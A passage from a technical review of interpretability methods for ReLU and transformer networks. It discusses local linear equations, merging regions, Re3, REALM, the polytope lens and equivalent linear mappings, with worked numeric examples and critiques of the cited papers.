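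A lender might still learn something about unusual borrowers from the other two equations, but they are based on little data. The high-quality group contains only about 32 defaults, and its equation has 55 coefficients. The equation's AUC of 0.987 on its training loans probably reflects overfitting, and the finding about the financial crisis depends on those 32 cases. The low-quality group contains only about 72 loans that didn't default.

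### Re3: one equation for each prediction

Explaining a single decision doesn't require merging, because the network's own local equation is enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents a tool for this called Re3, short for ReLU Region Reasoning. For each input, Re3 computes the local equation and multiplies each coefficient by its feature's value to get that feature's contribution. The contributions and the equation's constant add up to the network's score for a class. Re3 also averages the contributions over the test set to rank the features.

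Barua and colleagues tested Re3 on five tabular datasets, with networks of one hidden layer (8 neurons), two (8 and 4) and three (16, 8 and 4). They also applied it to image data. The last three columns show how many regions contained training examples:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 210 | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
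| Phone sensors | 31,991 | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 253,680 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spam emails | 4,601 | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

Re3 explains each prediction with one equation, but understanding the whole three-layer spam filter would mean reading 1,981 of them. The test emails fell in 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training emails.

#### Exact scores, approximate probabilities

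Barua and colleagues claim that Re3 reproduces individual predictions without error. They prove that the local equation holds throughout its region, and they check that Re3 has the same accuracy as the network. Equal accuracy alone would be weak evidence of fidelity, but the proof is enough to show that the scores match, apart from rounding errors.

They also describe Re3's probability contributions as exact, but these are approximations. To convert a feature's contribution from scores to probabilities, Re3 multiplies it by the slope of the softmax function at the current input, and that slope changes as the score changes. In Knauth's toy network, the input (2, 1) has a score of 8 and a probability of 0.9997. The second feature contributes 4 to the score, which Re3 converts to a probability contribution of about 0.0013. But lowering that feature from 1 to 0, which keeps the input in the same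 region, reduces the score to 4 and the probability to 0.982. That is a drop of about 0.018, roughly 13 times Re3's figure. Applying the softmax function to the new score and comparing the two probabilities would give the exact change.

#### How far a "what-if" question can go

People can use a local equation to answer questions such as "what if this petal were longer?", but only while the input stays in the region where that equation applies. Barua and colleagues therefore estimate each input's distance from the nearest border. With features measured in standard deviations, the median distance was only 0.109 in the three-layer Iris network, compared with 0.145 in the two-layer network.

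The paper's formula divides a neuron's z by the length of its weight vector. This gives the right distance for first-layer neurons but not for later ones, because their weights apply to the outputs of earlier neurons instead of the input features. The correct divisor is the length of the gradient of z with respect to the input features, which comes from the same calculation as the region's inequalities.

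In the toy network, the formula gives a distance of 0.37 for the input (2, 1), while the nearest border is 0.75 away. For the input (2, 4), it gives 0.50, but the nearest border is only 0.31 away. A user who trusted the 0.50 could cross a border without knowing it and get a wrong answer from the equation.

#### Agreement with domain knowledge

Barua and colleagues also claim that Re3's feature rankings agree with domain expertise. For the Iris data, Re3 ranks petal width and length above the sepal measurements, which fits what is known about these flowers. Most of the evidence, however, comes from comparing Re3's rankings with those from LIME and SHAP. Barua and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With three layers, Re3's correlation with SHAP ranged from 0.75 on the wheat seeds to 1 on the Iris data. Its correlation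 with LIME was only 0.48 on the spam data.

High agreement shows that the methods pick out similar features, but not that an expert would choose the same ones. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because Barua and colleagues criticize LIME and SHAP for being approximate. The researchers didn't ask experts to judge the explanations or test whether users understood them.

Another test compared the methods' stability over 50 runs with different random seeds. Re3's rankings never changed, while the average correlation between LIME's rankings fell as low as 0.09 on the spam data. Re3 has no random step, so its rankings for a fixed network could not have changed. This consistency is an advantage over LIME and SHAP, but the test doesn't show whether Re3's explanation would stay the same after retraining the network.

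### Correlated features

When two features nearly always move together, many different coefficients give almost the same predictions. The home-lending data contain two such features, the borrower's credit score when the loan began and the current one. If the two scores were always equal, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 would give the same predictions as 1 and 0, or 2 and −1. Someone reading the coefficients 2 and −1 would wrongly conclude that a higher value of one score raises the risk while a higher value of the other lowers it.

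The best reply is to penalize large coefficients, as Sudjianto and colleagues do. An L2 penalty, the sum of squares, is 0.5, 1 and 5 for the three pairs, so it selects the even split. An L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values, is 1, 1 and 3, so it rules out the last pair but doesn't distinguish between the first two.

A penalty makes the coefficients more stable, but it is a convention for picking one of the descriptions that fit the data equally well, so the even split isn't evidence that both credit scores matter equally. It is safer to interpret correlated features together. In this example the two coefficients always add up to 1, so raising both scores by one unit has the same effect for all three pairs.

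### Knowing where each equation applies

A loan officer with the three home-lending equations still needs the original network to determine which one applies to an applicant. The descriptions "middle", "low" and "high credit quality" summarize the borrowers in each group, but they are not rules for assigning a new applicant to a group. For example, an applicant with a good credit score and a high loan-to-value ratio could fit more than one description.

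One solution is to add a second readable model that predicts the group. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) first trains a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original. It then groups that network's activation patterns and fits a penalized linear model for each group. A logistic regression, called the explanatory gate, predicts the group from the input features. Its coefficients show which features make an input more likely to be assigned to one group than another.

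The gate predicted the groups almost perfectly on data about bicycle rentals and forest cover. It did less well on California house prices, where Cheng and colleagues used 150 groups. They attribute this to the groups being more numerous and fragmented, which makes them harder to describe with a simple linear rule.

In the main version of the method, the imitating network's activation patterns assign inputs to groups, and the gate only explains the groups. Where the gate and the patterns give different groups, the explanation is wrong. Cheng and colleagues also tested a version in which the gate assigns the groups itself, and found comparable accuracy. This version makes predictions without the network, and every step is a readable linear formula. On the tabular data, the main version was more accurate than the other interpretable models they tested, but less accurate than ordinary neural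 networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

This solution gives people more to read. For three groups and 55 features, a gate would add as many as 165 weights to the three equations. In both versions, each prediction is a weighted average of the groups' equations, though Cheng and colleagues adjust the weights in the average so that one group usually dominates. Near a border, changing a feature can affect the prediction through both the equations and their weights in the average, so a single coefficient doesn't give the full effect.

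More groups can also make explanations less stable. Cheng and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which the group with the highest linear score wins and random noise disturbs the input. They guarantee that the winning group stays the same only if its score leads by more than a threshold, which grows with √(2 ln(K − 1)) for K groups. The threshold is about 2.7 times as high for 150 groups as for three. The features that matter in a group are also harder to identify when the group has fewer examples.

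### Confidence intervals after grouping

Sudjianto and colleagues also check each refitted coefficient with the Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error. For the coefficient of 4.36 in the circles data, the ratio is about 5.5, which would be very unlikely if the feature had no effect.

Like the confidence intervals, the test does not account for the labels having helped to form the groups. Noise in the labels can influence the groups and then make an effect look stronger than it is. In a simpler case, an analyst who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, on features that have no effect, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. Reporting only that feature's interval, as if it were the only one tested, would be misleading.

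A good remedy is to train the network and form the groups on one part of the data, then refit the equations and compute the intervals on another. The intervals are then valid for those groups, although they don't show whether another network would produce the same groups. Splitting the data leaves less for each step. In the home-lending case, training and testing used about two thirds of the loans, so the remaining third might have been available for the second step.

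Penalized regressions need a different method, because the penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. For the Boston data, Sudjianto and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws random samples from the data and refits the model to each. After 100 repetitions, they concluded that the number of rooms has a significantly positive effect on price. Each repetition would need a newly trained network and new groups to include the uncertainty from grouping.

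### Retraining and refitting

Retraining can change the number of groups. The runs on the Boston data left about four equations on average, but the example Sudjianto and colleagues plotted had six. Another network trained on the home loans might have produced two groups of borrowers, or five, so it is risky to treat the three groups as types of borrower that exist independently of the network.

This matters less if the aim is to explain a network already in use, because its regions no longer change. To make claims about borrowers in general, researchers can train many networks and keep only the findings that most of them share. A positive effect of the number of rooms on house prices is more likely to appear in most networks than a particular division into groups.

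Refitted equations describe the labelled data instead of the network, so they may not explain the network's decisions. Suppose a bank's network rejected an applicant mainly because of a high loan-to-value ratio, but the refitted equation gives more weight to the credit score. The bank can't use that equation to explain the rejection, even if the equation predicts defaults better than the network does.

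The bank can avoid this problem by using the merged model's predictions instead of the network's. The refitted equations then explain the decisions because they produce them, although the bank must still explain how applicants are assigned to groups. If the bank keeps the network, it can explain each decision with Re3 or the network's own local equation, and use the merged equations only as a summary.

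### Experiments with people

*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) describes ReLU networks as "locally interpretable" because an exact linear equation gives each prediction. Exactness doesn't guarantee that people can use the equation, and the evidence on whether they can comes from simpler models.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran randomized experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants saw models that made the same predictions but used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see the coefficients. Those who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they weren't more likely to follow the model when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes,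 apparently because they had too much information.

The results support using fewer features and equations to help people predict what a model will do, but they give no reason to expect people to make better decisions. This is a concern for a bank that shows staff the equations partly to help them catch errors.

Even the first benefit isn't guaranteed. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited example texts to see how a classifier's prediction and explanation changed, then tried to predict its answers for new texts. They did only slightly better than guessing, and explanations didn't help, even when the classifier was a linear model that used only the words in the text. Such a model has a weight for every word, so the difficulty may come more from the equation's length than from its being linear.

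#### Logistic equations are harder than they look

The refitted equations for home loans come from logistic regression, so their coefficients apply to a score and not directly to the probability of default. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows how the same coefficient can change two people's risks by different amounts. In its example, Alice's risk is 10% and Bob's is 25%. A feature has a coefficient of 1.61, so raising it by one unit multiplies the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by five. Alice's odds rise from 1/9 to 5/9, which increases her risk by about 26 percentage points, to about 36%. Bob's odds rise from 1/3 to 5/3, which increases his risk by 37.5 points, to 62.5%.

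Dervovic and colleagues tested whether people could make such predictions. They showed 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan Chase the coefficients of small models with two features. For each model, participants had to say whether a change in one feature would raise or lower the output, and by about how much.

Each logistic model had a simplified version that replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1. Dividing a logistic coefficient by about 5.2 gives its effect on the probability in the simplified model, so a coefficient of 1.61 becomes 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob. The participants didn't know what kind of model either model was.

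Participants were only slightly better at identifying the direction of the change with the simplified models, because the sign of the coefficient shows the direction in both kinds of model. When they were asked about the size of the change, the share of correct answers was an estimated 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the simplified models. With the logistic models, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. Most participants still said that neither kind of model was easier to use.

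One could apply the same simplification to merged logistic equations. In tests on public credit and bankruptcy datasets, it reduced the AUC by at most about 0.003 on average. But it changes the probabilities. Alice's risk would be 41% instead of 36%, and risks below about 7% would become 0%, while those above about 93% would become 100%. That would be a serious problem for home loans, of which only about 1% default, unless the lender worked with a balanced sample.

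The study was small, and Dervovic and colleagues invented the simplified models it tested. But the participants had more training than most loan officers, and two coefficients are much easier to work with than 55. If trained people struggle to predict changes in a logistic model with two features, they probably couldn't do so reliably with the merged home-lending equations. Checking the signs of the coefficients is more realistic.

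A direct test would give each participant the merged equations, a single logistic regression or only the network's predictions. Participants would then predict the model's output for new applicants, identify which feature mattered most and look for deliberate errors. Those with the merged equations would also have to work out which equation applies to each applicant. Without such a test, the evidence shows that merging can make the list of equations much shorter, but not that it helps people understand the model better.

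## Does the method work for image and language models?

The method works only in part for image and language models. For a ReLU image network, the local equation at any single input is exact and easy to compute, but merging the equations is much less practical because almost every image has its own. Researchers therefore analyse individual equations, map flat slices of the input space, or look for meaning in groups of neighbouring regions. Most language models aren't piecewise linear. A linear map can still reproduce such a model's output for one text, but the map changes with every new text.

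### What changes with size

In the digit classifiers of Sattelberg and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image. A list of occupied regions for an image network is therefore about as long as the dataset. Each region's equations are also long, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes therefore has about 150 million coefficients per region.

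Most of these coefficients mean little on their own. In a credit model, the income coefficient applies to the same quantity for every applicant, but a pixel in the middle of a photograph may show a dog's nose in one image and grass in the next. We therefore learn almost nothing about how the network recognizes dogs from the effect of brightening that pixel.

### Convolution and max-pooling

Convolutional layers slide a small filter across an image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *SpecXAI* that this is an ordinary linear layer whose weight matrix repeats the same few weights in every row and is zero elsewhere. Wei and colleagues also treat batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values, as linear once training ends, because its scaling factors are then constant.

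Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each group. The position of that number depends on the image, but once the position is fixed, the layer copies the value there, which is a linear operation. The activation pattern therefore has to record the position of the largest number in every group as well as the neurons' states. Each comparison between the largest number and another in its group adds a linear inequality to the region's description.

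Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel in a four-pixel image from the one to its right, and ReLU and max-pooling then keep the largest increase. For the pixels (1, 2, 5, 4), the differences are 1, 3 and −1, so the output is 3 and the local equation is x₃ − x₂. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, to (1, 1, 2, 5), the output is still 3, but the local equation becomes x₄ − x₃.

The network detects the same edge in both images, but the coefficients look unrelated. The Euclidean distance between the two equations is about 2.4, while two such equations with no pixels in common would be only 2 apart. Their average is ½(x₄ − x₂), which gives 1 for the first image and 2 for the second. Grouping equations by their coefficients, as the merging algorithm for tabular data does, can therefore separate images that the network treats alike.

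### Taking one equation apart

Researchers can explain one prediction by its local equation alone, as Re3 does for tabular data. The coefficients are the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which standard software computes automatically. The constant is the output minus the coefficients times the input. It is zero in networks without biases, such as those in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025). Many heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on are pictures of this gradient.

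Druc and colleagues divide the equation into more readable parts. They split the network at a chosen layer and compute the matrix that takes the image to that layer. A singular value decomposition then turns the matrix into a set of image patterns, all perpendicular to each other, each with a strength. The contribution of one pattern to the output is

(match between pattern and image) × (strength) × (effect on the output).

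The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the network's output, so this step loses nothing.

The method has been applied to AlexNet and VGG11, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs. When the networks were split at the last convolutional layer, many patterns covered recognizable parts of the animal in the photograph, such as the wattle and plumage of a fowl. AlexNet's output for a hermit crab depended on a single pattern, while VGG11's output for an eagle was spread over a great many, with none dominant.

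Those figures depend on a simplification that can mislead. Druc and colleagues cancel positive contributions against negative ones, in order, until all that remain have the same sign. Suppose three patterns contribute 5, −4 and 3. The first two combine to 1, so the first pattern gets 25% of the total and the third gets 75%, although the first had the largest effect.

Heat maps of the coefficients also leave out the constant, which can account for most of the output. Druc and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce pictures of rotated squares. The patterns produced the square when the network had no biases, but when it had them, the constant produced most of the square and the patterns only corrected its edges.

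Comparing patterns across inputs could be a first step towards merging the pieces. In a network that predicted the air resistance of cars from their 3D shapes, the strongest pattern was similar for much of the dataset, and the next two were shared by smaller groups of cars. But Druc and colleagues don't combine the equations. They also judge the patterns by eye and don't test whether the patterns help people predict the network's behaviour.

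### Phrases as features

Merging has worked on text when the equations used phrases as features. In Zhao and colleagues' review classifier, each filter scores every phrase of one, two or three words, and max-pooling keeps the highest score. Each of the 150 features can therefore be traced to one phrase in the review, wherever it occurs. An explanation lists the phrases selected by the filters with the largest coefficients, such as "highly recommended" (positive) and "was inedible" (negative).

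Three of the six regions contained nearly all the test reviews:

| Region | Test reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4,755 | 44% |
| Mostly positive | 2,957 | 98% |
| Mostly negative | 2,285 | 1% |

The most important filters were largely the same in all three regions, though their coefficients were roughly twice as large in the mixed one. The merging algorithm joined all the regions into one, which suggested that the ReLU layer was unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by training a new network with logistic regression in place of the ReLU classifier. It classified 90.84% of the test reviews correctly, slightly more than the 90.67% of the network with six regions.

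The six regions describe only the last part of the network. The equation in terms of the original words also depends on which phrase each of the 150 filters selects, and almost no two reviews will have the same selections. Some filters are also hard to interpret. In the five reviews with the highest scores, the filter with the largest positive coefficient in the mixed region selected "seasonal", "night", "week", "evening" and "specials", and it isn't obvious why these words should signal a good review.

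### Exact maps of flat slices

Restricting a network's input to a plane turns it into a network with two inputs, whose regions a computer can list. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) usually uses the plane through three images, so every point on it is a weighted mixture of the three. Its algorithm works layer by layer, like AffineLens, and also finds the line where the predicted class changes.

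They compared fully connected and convolutional networks on the same slice for each of two datasets, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing:

| Network | Weights and biases | Regions, digits | Regions, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44,860 | 318 | 1,364 |
| Convolutional | 39,780 | 8,814 | 28,222 |

The convolutional networks had 20 to 28 times as many regions as the fully connected ones, despite having fewer parameters. Each filter applies the same weights at many positions, and each position adds its own border. In two-dimensional views of image networks, Wei and colleagues found that the borders of convolutional networks tended to form a regular grid, while those of fully connected networks were irregular.

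The slices can reveal mistakes. Humayun and colleagues generated images that lie exactly on the boundary between two classes. The images between "top" and "trouser" looked ambiguous, as they should, but some of those between the digits 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the network's boundary was poorly placed.

The method can handle large networks, but slowly. Finding 1,000 regions in VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, took about seven minutes. Humayun and colleagues also replaced a max-pooling layer with average pooling to simplify the calculation. A plane through three photographs covers only two of the thousands of directions in which an image can change, and most of the images on it don't look like photographs. The overview *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves the problem of efficiently extending the method to slices with more dimensions for future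 research.

### Groups of regions as units of meaning

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose a different use for the regions, which they call polytopes. They ask what basic units a network uses to represent ideas. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers prefer directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, and treat the distance along a direction as the strength of an idea.

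Black and colleagues object that a direction doesn't keep its meaning at every strength. They multiplied all the values in a hidden layer by the same number, which leaves the direction unchanged. For a picture of a cougar, the network's answer changed to "cheetah". The larger values had switched later neurons on or off, so the rest of the network applied a different equation. (In a ReLU network without biases this couldn't happen, because multiplying every z by a positive number never changes its sign.)

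Activation regions can show where a direction is valid. Each region is a set of hidden-layer values that give the neurons in that layer and later ones the same states. Within a region, the rest of the network is linear, so every direction has a fixed effect. Crossing a border changes the state of one neuron, which usually changes the region's linear equation only slightly. A network that has to treat two inputs alike can therefore send them to nearby regions. On this view, an idea corresponds to a group of neighbouring regions with similar equations, and directions remain useful inside the group but stop being reliable at its edges.

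This is close to approximate merging, except that Black and colleagues use the groups to label ideas and keep the original equations. Their argument requires the equations to change only slightly at the borders between pieces, so they assume that no weights are unusually large. In Knauth's toy network, by contrast, a single neuron raised a coefficient from 1 to 17.

#### The experiments

The first experiment grouped hidden activations from the image model InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. Most groups appeared to have a single meaning, such as one kind of animal or strings of DNA letters. Grouping the on/off patterns alone also worked. One group contained "http" and "https", and another contained words for patients in medical trials.

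This evidence is weaker than it seems. Black and colleagues note that similar activations should have similar meanings in any network that computes a fairly smooth function, whether or not it has linear regions. They also point out that an on/off pattern confines the activations to a small area, so the pattern retains much of the information in them. GPT-2 also uses GELU, a smooth activation function, so its on/off patterns don't mark regions with exact linear equations.

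A second experiment measured the density of borders between linear pieces in InceptionV1. For pairs of images, Black and colleagues counted the neurons whose state differed and divided that count by the distance between the images' hidden activations. Borders were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers, and did not appear in an untrained network.

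The third prediction, that the network's predicted class would change where a scaled activation crossed many borders, was only partly right. Borders were densest when Black and colleagues shrank the activations to about half their size. When they enlarged the activations, the predicted class often changed in areas with few borders. The borders may show where a direction becomes too weak to keep its meaning, but not where it becomes too strong.

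#### Why others prefer directions

Directions can be combined, so 20 of them can describe every combination of 20 independent properties a text might have, such as being in French, being about law or being sarcastic. Using separate groups of regions would require about a million labels, one for each combination. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping method allows only one feature to be active at a time, and that this prevents it from breaking a network down into parts people can understand separately.

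Their own results also support interpreting networks through directions. They used a standard method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2, expecting that these might change meaning across regions, but most had a single meaning. Studying directions has also worked in practice. For example, it helped researchers understand a curve-detecting circuit in an image model well enough to rebuild it by hand.

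Black and colleagues aren't sure the benefits of regions justify the extra complexity, and suggest combining the two approaches by looking for several components within each activation pattern. Regions add little if most of a network's directions keep their meaning over the range of activations that occurs in practice. If many directions don't, a description that uses only directions will fail for some inputs without warning.

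### Where transformers stop being piecewise linear

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Three common parts of a transformer curve the function:

- **Smooth activations.** GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. This factor rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the slope changes at every point instead of at a border.
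- **Normalization.** A normalization layer divides a token's values by a measure of their overall size, which itself depends on the values.
- **Attention.** Each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens. The model computes both the weights and the information from the text, so attention multiplies quantities that change together.

Replacing GELU with ReLU would remove only the first of these curves, so there is no exact list of linear pieces to merge, however much computation is available.

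### A linear map for a single text

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) nonetheless shows that a linear map can reproduce a transformer's output exactly for one text. Each of the three operations above multiplies some values by factors that depend on the input. Golden runs the text through the model, freezes those factors at their values for that text, and computes the gradient of the resulting linear function. Multiplying this gradient, called the "detached Jacobian", by the input gives the model's output.

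Swish, an activation function similar to GELU, shows how this works. It multiplies z by the S-shaped curve at z. At z = 2 the curve's value is 0.881, so the frozen map is 0.881z. The table compares it with the tangent, which is the straight line with the function's own slope at 2:

| z | Swish | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
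| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |

The frozen map is exact at 2 and needs no constant. Near 2, the tangent is much more accurate, because freezing the factor ignores how it changes with z. A ReLU network's local equation gives the correct output and slope throughout its region. Golden's map gives the output at one point, and its coefficients can't be used to predict how the output would change if a word were slightly different.

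In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, Golden found that the reconstruction differed from the true output by only about one part in a million. In double precision, Golden reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³, so the difference comes from rounding. The close match confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the models are simple. For any nonzero input and any output, there is a matrix that turns the input into the output, however complicated the model is.

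Decomposing the map gives more informative results, as Druc and colleagues do for images. Golden finds that a few patterns account for most of the map and that many of these patterns correspond to recognizable concepts. Golden also uses the maps to insert concepts into unrelated text, which is better evidence that the maps capture something the model uses. Arcadia Science has applied similar mappings to models of gene expression and of the link between genes and traits.

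### Pooling maps from many texts

Some researchers combine linear maps from different inputs, usually by averaging them. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) uses one average Jacobian for a whole relation, such as from a word to its plural. Multiplying the model's representation of a word by this Jacobian approximates the representation of the related word. For relations between word forms, this worked nearly as well as an earlier method that also adds a constant. The tests covered only GPT-J and Llama-7b, two older models, and didn't examine whether the models use the averaged map to produce their answers.

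The "Jacobian lens" averages far more broadly. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), it takes the Jacobian from a middle layer to the final layer and averages it over tokens. In the terms used for tabular data, this merges all the maps into one group. Researchers then use the averaged matrix to translate the model's hidden values into words.

Averaging slopes can give the same result as refitting a linear model to the network's outputs. Stein's lemma guarantees this when the inputs follow a normal distribution, and recent work uses it to interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximate least-squares fit. For other inputs, the two can differ. For example, a single ReLU neuron has slopes of 0, 1 and 1 at the inputs −1, 1 and 3. These slopes average 0.67, but the least-squares line fitted to the neuron's outputs of 0, 1 and 3 has a slope of 0.75.

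No study seems to have reduced a language model to a short list of linear maps with a rule for choosing among them. One obstacle is the size of the maps. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, the map from one token to the output has nearly 17 million entries, and a text of 100 tokens has 100 such maps. A more basic obstacle is that Golden's maps don't come with regions of inputs where they apply. A ReLU network's activation pattern determines exactly which inputs share an equation, so merging can start from correct groups. But each map of a transformer is guaranteed to hold only for the text it was computed from, so using one map for even two texts is an approximation.
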